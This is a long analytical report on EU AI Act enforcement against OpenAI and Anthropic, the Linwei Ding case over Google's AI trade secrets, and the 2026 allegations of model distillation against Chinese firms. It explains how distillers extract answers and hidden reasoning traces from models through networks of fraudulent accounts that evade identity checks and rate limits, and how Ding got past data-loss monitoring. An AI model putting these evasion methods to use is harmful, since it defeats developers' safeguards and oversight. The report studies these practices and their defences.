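Virkkunen told ECO (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026) that the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. If she is right, stricter reporting rules will have only a limited effect, because developers cannot report incidents they have not noticed.

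KultureGeek reports that the replies arrived on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It had not announced any finding that either company broke the Act.

### From a request to a fine

The Act gives the Commission four main powers over developers of general-purpose models.

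| Power | What the Commission can do | OpenAI and Anthropic by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request (Article 91) | Ask for documents and answers | Replies under assessment |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model, directly or through independent experts | None announced |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Ask for better safeguards or, in serious cases, for the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None announced |
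| Fine (Article 101) | Fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The Commission would normally move to an evaluation if the answers to a request were not enough to judge compliance, or if it wanted to investigate a systemic risk. It can also discuss possible measures with the developer first and make the developer's promises binding. Mätzler notes that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". Even so, failing to answer one or giving misleading information can itself lead to a fine, according to Mondaq.

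*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out how evaluations and proceedings work. Evaluators may ask for access to a model's source code, weights and the infrastructure that runs it, up to the full access the developer's own employees have. In urgent cases, the European Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act.

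Such broad access creates its own security risk. The Commission may require the developer to switch off logs of the evaluators' activity, as far as needed to keep the evaluation confidential. A company that watched the tests could learn what the Commission knows or prepare its model to pass. According to EFE, the Commission was already negotiating with Anthropic in July over how to test Mythos without letting the company obtain sensitive information. But RAND recommends logging access to sensitive files even at SL1. If someone hijacked an evaluator's account while the logs were off, the developer might never find out.

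Before it appoints outside experts, the Commission must consider whether they have suitable security protocols. The regulation does not specify which attackers those protocols should guard against. The Commission could avoid much of the danger by testing a model's behaviour through an ordinary programming interface and asking for the weights only when it cannot answer its question otherwise.

Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages. The developer can also see the evidence, though the Commission may show some confidential documents only to the developer's outside lawyers and experts.

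For any company with a turnover above EUR 500 million, 3 per cent of turnover is the higher limit. A developer with a turnover of EUR 20 billion could be fined up to EUR 600 million. Some press reports, including the one in The Indian Express, mention fines of up to 7 per cent. That ceiling applies to prohibited practices, such as the AI-generated intimate images covered in The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), not to breaches of Article 55.

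OpenAI could also argue that the Commission cannot fine it for the Hugging Face attack because the attack happened before the Commission had the power to issue fines. OpenAI's duties under Article 55 already applied in July 2026 to models released since August 2025, but the power to fine began only on 2 August 2026. The Commission would then have to show that the underlying failure, such as poor risk assessment, continued into August.

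The Commission has time to build that case, because it normally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years unless court proceedings extend it. The questions of 6 November alone would give the Commission until November 2031.

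## The Google trade secrets case

The AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer for weak security. Trade secret law is meant to punish the thief and stop anyone from using the stolen files, which such a fine does not do. One of the best-known AI cases under trade secret law is the American prosecution of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied confidential files about the company's AI data centres while looking for a new career in China.

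### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software for the graphics chips in its AI data centres, and the job gave him access to confidential documents about how those centres work. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading them to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued until 2 May 2023. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They claimed that 105 documents contained trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026).

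The secrets were designs for Google's own AI chips, for the machines and networks that join thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and for the software that divides the work among the chips. They did not include model weights. Like algorithmic insights, the designs are useful only to someone who can pay for a data centre.

In June 2022 the head of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, offered Ding the job of chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. By May 2023 Ding had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan, to build software for managing large groups of AI chips. He told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's system. He did not tell Google about either company.

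### How Google noticed

According to the indictment, Google had guards, badges, two-factor login, logs of file transfers and software that monitored certain data leaving the network. Ding got past the monitoring software by copying text from the documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, saving the notes as PDFs and uploading the PDFs. The new files presumably lacked whatever marked the originals as confidential.

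A limit on outgoing data would not have helped. Even at 100 kilobytes a page, the 14,000 pages come to 1.4 gigabytes. Spread over the year, that is about 4 megabytes a day, roughly the size of one photograph. A one-terabyte model is about 700 times as large as all the pages together.

Google first noticed Ding's activity on or after 2 December 2023, when he uploaded more files from China to a second personal account. On 8 December, he told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and did not intend to leave Google. He also signed a statement that he had deleted all the confidential material in his possession. On 14 December, he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024, and he resigned on 26 December.

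On 29 December Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. It then locked his laptop, searched his network activity history and found the earlier uploads, which had gone on for a year. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

Google's logs therefore contained evidence of the theft for up to nineteen months before anyone acted on it. The most avoidable mistake probably came on 8 December, when Google already suspected Ding but accepted his written promise and apparently didn't search the logs for three more weeks. A public sales pitch finally exposed him, and a more careful thief would have avoided making one.

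The badge system failed too. Surveillance footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge on three days in December when he was in China. Google had an alarm for employees whose badge and login placed them in different locations, but the indictment does not mention it going off. Google's automatic restrictions on network access from China did not prevent the upload of 2 December.

Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports the defence's claim that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, but the indictment describes access to the trade secrets as limited to staff whose work required it. Ding worked on software for graphics chips, but he also took designs for Google's own chips and network cards. Stricter limits on access to other teams' files might have kept some of those designs from him.

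### What the prosecution had to prove

The US Economic Espionage Act contains two easily confused offences. Both involve taking a trade secret, but they differ in whom the thief intends to benefit.

| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended benefit | Economic, for anyone other than the owner | Of any kind, for a foreign government or its instrumentality or agent |
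| State of mind | Intends that benefit, and knows or intends that the owner will suffer | Intends or knows that the theft will benefit the foreign state |
| Maximum for each count | 10 years in prison and $250,000 | 15 years in prison and $5 million |

Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft in March 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. In February 2025 they increased the theft counts to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage, one for each category of secrets.

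Ding argued that he could not be guilty of espionage because no government had sponsored the theft and he had never handed anything over. Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria rejected both arguments. The offence requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure, and the benefit to the foreign state may be strategic or reputational. But even at that stage, the judge doubted that Ding had wanted to help China rather than himself.

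Most of the evidence about the Chinese state dated from late 2023. Ding applied to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai, and wrote that his product would help China reach an international level of computing power. An internal Zhisuan memo described plans to sell services to government agencies and universities. In January 2026, after an 11-day trial and about three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted him on all 14 counts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described the verdict as the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

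Chhabria overturned that conviction on 20 August. Ding had uploaded the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, and the judge found insufficient evidence that he meant to benefit the Chinese government at that time. The later evidence showed only that he had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to the order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Prosecutors pointed out that Ding had downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, when he did have such plans. The judge answered that they had never argued at trial that the download was itself a theft.

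The ruling seems right, since the Act ties the intent to the theft. But it leaves prosecutors with a problem, because an engineer may well copy files first and look for buyers later. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that prosecutors usually prove a state link through messages, payments or a documented relationship. The charge can succeed, as it did in 2024 when the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Xiaoqing Zheng's conviction for conspiracy to commit economic espionage.

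The theft counts were easier to decide. In an order of 29 June, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files.

### A year in prison, less a day

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for the seriousness of the offence. He also ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Reports of the fine differ. It was $25,000 according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, but $2,500 according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

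Even with the larger fine, Ding owes only about as much as Rongshu had offered to pay him for fourteen and a half months of work. His lawyers argued that the real punishment was that he had lost his career, Zhisuan was defunct, and he might have to leave the United States. Those consequences would probably frighten most engineers in California, but they would matter less to someone who already planned to move to China and had a company there.

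Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the acquittal on the espionage counts.

On 19 October the US State Department also imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the Chinese start-up programme MiraclePlus and on three firms linked to MiraclePlus. Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026) gives the legal basis as the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. The department could decide without a jury that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in or benefited from a significant theft. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies ever investing in Zhisuan. According to the indictment, Ding signed an agreement giving a MiraclePlus affiliate 7 per cent of Zhisuan in return for capital. Both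 accounts could be true if the affiliate never provided the capital.

### The same theft under EU law

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 would make some of this easier, because Google would not have to prove that Ding meant to benefit anyone. But it is a civil law, so Google would have to sue, and the lawsuit could not send him to prison.

Article 2 protects information that meets three conditions:

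- People who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it.
- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps, under the circumstances, to keep it secret.

Ding's lawyers contested all three points under the similar American definition. They argued that Google's patents already disclosed much of the technology, that one document was worth no more than a single piece of a puzzle, and that Google had protected its files badly. The first argument is weak under the Directive, because a particular combination of well-known parts can be secret even if each part is public. The second fails for much the same reason when someone takes more than a hundred documents that fit together.

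Article 4 makes it unlawful to acquire a secret by copying files without the holder's consent. Ding's permission to read the files does not matter, and he had acquired the secrets once he copied them, even if he never used them. Using or disclosing a secret is a separate wrong, which covers people who obtained the secret unlawfully or who break a duty of confidence. It also covers later recipients who knew, or ought to have known, that the secret came from someone using or disclosing it unlawfully. Zhisuan would struggle to claim that it did not know, since Ding, its chief executive, had made the copies. An investor who only provided money would be harder to hold liable.

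A court can order the defendant to stop using the secret and to destroy the files or hand them over. It can issue a temporary order before the full case begins, but the holder must then start the case promptly and may have to put up money in case the order turns out to be unjustified. When deciding on these orders, the court must weigh, among other things, the secret's value, the defendant's conduct and the measures the holder took to protect it.

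A court can award damages against an infringer who knew, or ought to have known, that they were infringing. It can take into account the holder's lost profits and the infringer's unfair gains, or instead award at least the licence fee the infringer would have owed. The first method might produce little for Google if Ding never used the files. The second would require setting a price for designs that Google presumably would not license to a competitor.

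A lawsuit can expose the secret further, because the claimant has to describe it. Article 9 forbids the people involved in the case from using or disclosing it. The court may also restrict documents and hearings to a small group, but the group must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. If the defendant is a rival developer, at least one of its people will learn what the claimant considers valuable.

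Each member state sets its own time limit for suing, up to six years, and decides when the period begins. Under a three-year limit that begins with the copying, Google would have had to sue over the last of the 2022–23 uploads by May 2026. It would have until late December 2026 if the period begins when the holder discovers the theft. If stolen weights go unnoticed for years, a period that begins with the copying could expire before the developer knows it has a claim.

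Criminal punishment depends on national law. The EU's hacking directive is of little use against an insider like Ding, because it targets people who enter a system without right. Germany's Trade Secrets Act goes further than the EU rules. It allows up to three years in prison for certain thefts of secrets and up to five for disclosing a secret knowing that it is to be used abroad. Use abroad is easier to prove than benefit to a foreign government, so a German prosecutor would avoid the problem that ended the American espionage case. To get the higher penalty, the prosecutor would still have to show that Ding used or disclosed the secrets, and his lawyers maintained that he had done neither.

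### Weights, downloads and a conversation

Closed weights fit the Directive's definition of a trade secret well. People outside the developer and its partners can't readily get them, and having them would save a rival a great deal of money. They remain secret when stored with a cloud company if that company has a duty to keep them confidential. They also remain secret when the public can question the model, because its answers don't contain the weights. However, the Directive allows people to study and test a product they have lawfully obtained, which matters when someone uses the answers to train a competing model.

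Weights that the developer has published cannot be a trade secret, because anyone can download them. The developer may still have rights under its licence, and the training code and data it held back can remain secret.

If a thief posts stolen model weights online, they soon cease to be secret, and someone who downloads them a month later may not be infringing. The holder therefore has less protection against people who download the model than against the thief. The thief remains liable for damages and cannot ask a court to lift an order on the ground that the secret is now public, because the thief made it public.

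A training method described in conversation is the hardest of these to protect, even though the Directive covers information in any form. Suppose a researcher moves to another laboratory and tells her new colleagues over lunch how to keep a large training run from failing. If few people elsewhere know the method and her old employer restricted it, it may well be a trade secret, and she may have broken her duty of confidence. Her new employer is liable only if it knew or ought to have known about the breach.

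She can answer that this is what she knows how to do. The Directive does not allow employers to restrict employees' use of experience and skills honestly acquired in the normal course of their work. It also lets a rival discover the same method independently, which happens often in a field where many people work on the same problems. A lunch conversation is also harder to prove because it leaves no upload log. Even with Ding's PDFs, account records and signed statement, it took a jury trial to establish that he had stolen trade secrets.

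### What counts as reasonable steps

The third condition makes legal protection depend on actual security, so a developer that drops its security measures may lose the legal protection too. This makes the model providers' argument against the EU code, that existing law already protected weights, partly circular where it relies on trade secret law.

The holder's steps to protect a secret must be reasonable, but they need not have prevented the theft. Otherwise, the law would protect only secrets that nobody had stolen. The jury must have accepted that Google's steps were reasonable despite its mistakes, because it could not have convicted Ding of theft without finding that the files were trade secrets. A European court might not reach the same result, but guards, logs, confidentiality agreements and limited access would be good evidence of reasonable steps there too.

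Which secrecy measures are reasonable also depends on the information. An access list of 160,000 people might be acceptable for a staff handbook but would look careless for a model's weights. Labels matter too. Ding's lawyers told the jury that Google had marked even a picture of a cartoon as confidential, which suggests employees could not rely on the label to know what was secret.

The Directive does not mention any security standard, so following one should help but cannot settle the question. An ISO 27001 certificate, like Anthropic's, would be some evidence, but it does not show whether engineers can copy design documents into a notes app. Records of the controls on the particular files would be more persuasive, such as who could open them and how often someone reviewed the list.

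The EU code's Appendix 4 is more directly relevant. A developer that follows it would have a strong case for its weights but a weaker one for its training methods. Meeting RAND's SL2 or SL3 could serve as similar evidence, though a court would probably want to see the actual measures rather than the developer's own claim to have reached a level.

A published standard can also help the defendant. If a company promises SL3 and its own audit finds gaps, the defendant's lawyers will quote the audit, which gives companies a reason to promise little. Courts could reduce this problem by judging companies on the protection they put in place rather than the level they promised. A developer that aims for SL3 and reaches SL2 has still protected its weights better than one that aims for SL1 and reaches it.

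The AI Act is a better tool than trade secret claims for raising AI developers' security, because a regulator can punish a careless developer without rewarding the thief. If developers needed very strong security to have a claim, a court would dismiss the claims of those who fell short. The thief could then keep using the model, which would be bad for everyone else if the model is dangerous.

### Keeping secrets from regulators

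A developer can't use the Directive to refuse a regulator's request, because Article 1 leaves in place the EU and national rules that require companies to disclose secrets to public authorities. A confidential report to the AI Office doesn't make the information public, so the developer can still claim it as a trade secret.

Developers nevertheless have good reasons to worry. Spies could get into the AI Office's files, and officials and outside experts may later work for competitors. If a regulator leaks a training method, compensation will not make it secret again. Article 78 of the AI Act requires confidentiality, but Ding also owed Google a duty of confidence and took its trade secrets anyway.

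Secrecy is a problem for the regulator because the company decides what to call secret. The regulator cannot check that a developer's weights are safe, or that a model has passed its tests, without the relevant facts. Companies habitually label too much as confidential, and the cartoon in Google's files is a trivial example. They do this because they lose nothing by overlabeling but could lose a lawsuit over something they failed to label.

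The regulator has the better case on access itself, but it should generally get that access in the way developers prefer. An official who needs to know whether a training method creates a risk can often read about it on the developer's premises, without keeping a copy. The AI Office could then store its conclusions instead of the details of the method. Reading on site would slow down investigations, and a company under suspicion should not be able to insist on it when evidence might disappear.

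The Directive also contains an exception for people who reveal misconduct or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. An engineer who reports that a developer has lied about how it protects its weights could rely on this exception. It would be much less likely to cover her if she published the weights to prove her point.

### Beyond the reach of a court

Trade secret law works best against people who have something to lose in a country with functioning courts. An engineer who wants to keep working in Europe has reason not to take files to a new job, and an established rival has reason not to accept them, because a court could issue an injunction against its product. Much of this deterrence happens privately, when a company's lawyers tell new employees to bring nothing from their previous employer.

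If the FBI had arrived two days later, Ding might have been in Beijing with the files, and the verdict would have made little difference to him. A European civil claim would have been even slower. A court can order someone to delete model weights, but it cannot reliably check whether another copy exists, and a single forgotten disk is enough to defeat the order.

This law poses little risk to a foreign intelligence service, because states are generally immune from lawsuits in each other's courts over spying, and their officers rarely keep assets where the victim can seize them. The holder may have more success suing companies that later use the secret. The Directive prohibits the sale and import of "infringing goods", meaning goods that benefit significantly from a stolen secret, when the seller knew or ought to have known of the theft. That could keep a chip based on Google's designs out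 of the European market. It is less certain whether an AI model that Europeans use over the internet counts as "goods", but a court with jurisdiction over the company could still prohibit it from using the secret.

American sanctions reach a little further because they can cut a foreign company off from US banks without a trial. China's commerce ministry rejected the October measures and promised a response, according to the Associated Press article *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Sanctions can make stolen technology less profitable, but a government that wants a model for its own use does not need to profit from it.

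The Directive's remedies are also available only to the holder of the trade secret, which leaves out the victims in the worst cases. If a criminal group uses stolen weights to attack hospitals, the hospitals have no claim under the Directive.

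## Copying models through their answers

A company can distil a rival's AI model by training its own model on the rival model's answers. It doesn't need to copy any of the rival's files, whereas Linwei Ding had to copy Google's files to take its designs. Locked rooms and bandwidth limits don't prevent distillation, because the company never takes the rival's weights.

Distillation is also a normal and lawful technique. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that leading developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. The disputes of 2026 are about companies that distil someone else's model without permission.

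### How distillation works

To copy an ability from a stronger model, known as the teacher, the distiller first chooses prompts that make the teacher use that ability. For programming, these might be thousands of coding tasks. A single prompt usually looks harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a request for a careful data analysis with complete reasoning, which becomes suspicious only when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations.

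Next, the distiller saves the teacher's answers and throws out the bad ones, for example by running any code they contain to see whether it works. The most useful material is often the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes out before its final answer. The working for a maths problem, unlike the bare answer, shows a method that also solves other problems. Developers therefore often hide the full trace from customers.

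The distiller then trains its own model, the student, to predict the teacher's text one token at a time. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability *p*, the penalty is −ln *p*, which is 3.9 for a probability of 2 per cent and 0.5 for 60 per cent. Training changes the student's weights to reduce this penalty, which makes the student more likely to produce the same tokens as the teacher. A developer that distils its own model can also use the probabilities the teacher gave to every other token. An outsider normally sees only the text, so it needs more examples to learn the same thing.

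A teacher model can also grade a student model's answers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. Such grades can be used to train a student model through reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error.

### What the student learns

Distillation works best for skills that the examples cover thoroughly. DeepSeek demonstrated this in its January 2025 paper on its own reasoning model, R1. It trained a student model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The student solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a 2024 American maths competition, while R1, which is about twenty times as large, solved 79.8 per cent. A model of the student's size that learned by trial and error, without R1's examples, solved 47 per cent.

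The student learns much less about anything the prompts leave out. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a transfer of skills with "minimal performance loss". But according to Asia Times, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that models built through unauthorised distillation campaigns "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Both statements can be true if the student nearly matches the teacher on the tasks it was trained on and does worse on others.

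The student also needs basic abilities, which developers build in pretraining, using enormous amounts of text and computing power, and refine in post-training. A company without the chips for pretraining can't make up for them by collecting Claude's answers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects measures against distillation to affect mainly the post-training of intermediate releases.

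Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. That seems right for a distiller that collects useful answers and discards refusals, but a distiller could also choose to train its student to refuse dangerous requests.

### The allegations of 2026

In February OpenAI warned American lawmakers that DeepSeek was targeting its models. Google reported similar attempts to clone its Gemini model but named no one, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*. Anthropic then disclosed the 24,000 fraudulent accounts on 23 February. It attributed over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000, or about 1 per cent, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

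Kratsios made the accusation official on 23 April in a memo to the heads of US government departments. The memo refers to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. The White House promised to share intelligence with American developers and look for ways to hold the distillers accountable, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. The State Department then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

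On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint cybersecurity advisory, listed in NSA's *News & Highlights* (2026). The advisory names six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies accuse them of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024.

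Anthropic published much larger numbers two days later. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives more than 151 million exchanges for Alibaba and 23 million for Moonshot between May and July, 12.1 million for DeepSeek in two weeks of July, and 3.4 million for Z.AI in June and July.

The September report's figures for Alibaba are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic told two senators in June about 28.8 million exchanges from 25,000 accounts between April and June. The September report gives five times as many exchanges but only about 3,500 accounts. Anthropic may have found more traffic since June or counted a different set of accounts.

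Some of the traffic may have been used to serve customers rather than to train models. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude, about 300,000 in ten days, and passed off the answers as coming from its Kimi model. Moonshot could also have kept those answers as training data. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) adds that some exchanges contained sensitive information about individuals and multinational companies, so the customers may have been victims too.

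### The evidence and the replies

Anthropic says it identified the three companies in February with "high confidence". It used network addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Accounts linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

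This evidence is fairly specific, and a company would struggle to explain all of it as coincidence. But Anthropic summarised its records without publishing them, and it competes with the companies it accuses. The government's advisory is only partly independent confirmation, since it draws on the developers' own disclosures for some points. In it, the agencies say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld notes that they present no direct evidence that the state ordered or coordinated the campaigns.

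According to SecureWorld, the advisory links DeepSeek's distillation to the training of V3 and R1, which DeepSeek first released in December 2024 and January 2025. Most of the American models the advisory lists as targets, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out later, so they could have helped with updates to V3 and R1 but not with the original versions that made DeepSeek famous.

The agencies also accuse Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) includes only one distillation case involving Fable or the related Mythos models. Infobae reports that Z.AI tried to distil Fable but gave up because the defences were too strong. If this is the same case, Anthropic's report does not support the claim about Moonshot, though the agencies may have other evidence.

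The Chinese embassy called the April claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In September, its spokesman described the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six companies answered requests for comment. Moonshot had told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3 improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation. A model can benefit from both, so evidence of a better architecture would not rule out distillation.

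### How much the copying explains

Outsiders have offered opinions on this but few numbers. One point of comparison is the number of examples DeepSeek used in its R1 experiment. The exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would provide less than a fifth as many, even if every one were usable. The 151 million attributed to Alibaba would provide almost 190 times as many as the experiment used. On volume alone, distillation could have made a large difference to Alibaba's post-training, while the February campaign attributed to DeepSeek looks more like a useful supplement.

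In late November, Reuters cited unnamed sources who said that American developers' improved safeguards had slowed both Z.AI and Moonshot (carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). Z.AI missed its November target for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly for this reason. Moonshot had started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead.

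If the sources are right, these companies relied on distillation enough to notice its loss. But they kept developing models without their preferred teacher models, and Z.AI released a smaller update that same month. The evidence fits Chan's view that distillation speeds up post-training, but does not support the stronger claim that Chinese developers could not build good models on their own.

The agencies also say DeepSeek's claim that V3 cost $5.6 million to train is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research.

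### What the copied text would have cost

Anthropic has counted exchanges rather than tokens, so this estimate of the cost assumes an average answer of 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. Exame, citing Fortune, puts Fable's price at $50 per million output tokens. Most of the traffic went to cheaper Opus models, so the table also shows half that price.

| Traffic | Exchanges | Output tokens | Cost at $25 per million | Cost at $50 per million |
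|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February report | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | $7,500 | $15,000 |
| Three companies, February report | 16 million | 32 billion | $0.8 million | $1.6 million |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 302 billion | $7.6 million | $15.1 million |
| All companies, September report | About 200 million | 400 billion | $10 million | $20 million |

Long programming sessions could easily average 10,000 tokens, which would raise the cost in the last row to between $50 million and $100 million, plus the cost of the prompts. That is still less than the hundreds of millions it takes to develop a leading model, and it buys text that already contains the results of much of that work.

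The distillers probably paid only a fraction of the official price, because they bought access from unofficial resellers. But a distiller that paid the full price would have copied just as much. The developer's real loss is any business that goes to a cheaper competitor, and that is far harder to estimate.

At about four bytes per token, Alibaba's 302 billion tokens come to 1.2 terabytes, about the size of a large model's weights. A bandwidth limit would not have caught this transfer, because the tokens went out as ordinary replies to customers, spread across three months. The EU code's suggestion to limit output rates has the same weakness, because it is meant to protect weights.

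### Defences and their cost to ordinary users

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so a Chinese distiller first has to hide where it is. Identity checks make this harder, and Anthropic has tightened them for students, security researchers and start-ups, whose accounts distillers had abused most often. Genuine members of these groups now have more paperwork, and some will lack the documents or won't want to hand them over.

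Resellers get around the checks with large networks of accounts, replacing each account the developer closes. Anthropic found one network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated requests. Such a network could also evade rate limits. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges over 92 days average about 1.6 million a day, which would be 82 per account if split across 20,000 accounts. A programmer who works with Claude all day might send more than that, so a limit low enough to stop the network would also block some of the best customers.

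Developers therefore look for accounts that behave alike. They compare payment details, timing and the structure of prompts, and the agencies suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance. This is probably the most useful defence, but when distillers are rare, even a good detector can flag more innocent customers than distillers. Suppose a developer has 5 million accounts, 25,000 of them run by distillers, and its detector catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It will flag 23,750 distillers and 49,750 innocent customers.

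The agencies recommend giving suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them, because a distiller who knew would switch to another account. In the example above, two thirds of the people who received those answers would be innocent. The Next Web objects that they would have no way to know their answers had been made worse. A hospital or an engineering firm could act on an answer that its supplier deliberately degraded, and slowing down a competitor doesn't seem to justify that risk. Asking suspected customers for identification is slower and alerts distillers, but it lets innocent customers clear up the mistake.

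Hiding the reasoning trace denies distillers the most valuable training material, but customers who want to know how a model reached its answer then get only a summary or nothing. Hiding the trace also isn't a complete defence, because distillers have asked models to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer, and Anthropic says that Alibaba and Moonshot found ways to extract Claude's traces. A reconstruction may be good enough to train on even if it differs from the original reasoning.

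Cooperation between developers would help, since Moonshot's reported move to Google's and Meta's models suggests that distillers blocked by one company turn to another's models. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other developers and cloud providers. SecureWorld points out that the agencies want more sharing but do not specify who should organise it or what legal protection the companies would have. European developers would need to be careful about data protection and competition law if they exchanged customer information.

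### Whether it is theft

European trade secret law does not clearly cover distillation. The Trade Secrets Directive allows people to learn a secret by observing, studying or testing a product that is publicly available, or one they lawfully possess if they have no valid legal duty to limit what they learn from it. A customer of an online chatbot does not possess the model, but a service that anyone can sign up for is arguably available to the public. The Directive's preamble treats such study as lawful "except when otherwise contractually agreed", so whether distillation is lawful may depend on the developer's terms of service.

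The developer must also identify the secret. The model's answers are hardly secret, because anyone can ask for them, and its skill at programming is an ability rather than information. Hidden reasoning traces are a better candidate because the developer deliberately withholds them. A distiller that used false identities to extract them would struggle to rely on the freedom to test a product, since the Directive also prohibits acquiring secrets through conduct contrary to honest commercial practices.

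A contract claim is simpler. OpenAI's policy prohibits using its models' answers to build models that replicate their abilities, and Anthropic says the February campaigns violated its terms of service. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it. If a reseller opened the accounts, the company that trained on the answers may never have accepted the terms. The developer of the copied model would also have to prove its loss and then enforce any judgment, probably in China.

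Copyright offers developers little help. EU law protects a work only if it reflects its author's own creative choices, and a model's answer usually has no human author on the developer's side. If anyone made creative choices, it was the person who wrote the prompt, in this case the distiller. The result is much the same in the United States, where a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 that copyright requires a human author.

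US trade secret law is more promising for developers. It permits reverse engineering but treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, so using fake accounts could be improper. In *Compulife v. Newman*, another federal appeals court held in 2020 that using a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A developer could argue that collecting its model's answers in bulk is similar. But the bot copied part of the secret database behind Compulife's quotes, while a student model contains no part of the teacher's weights.

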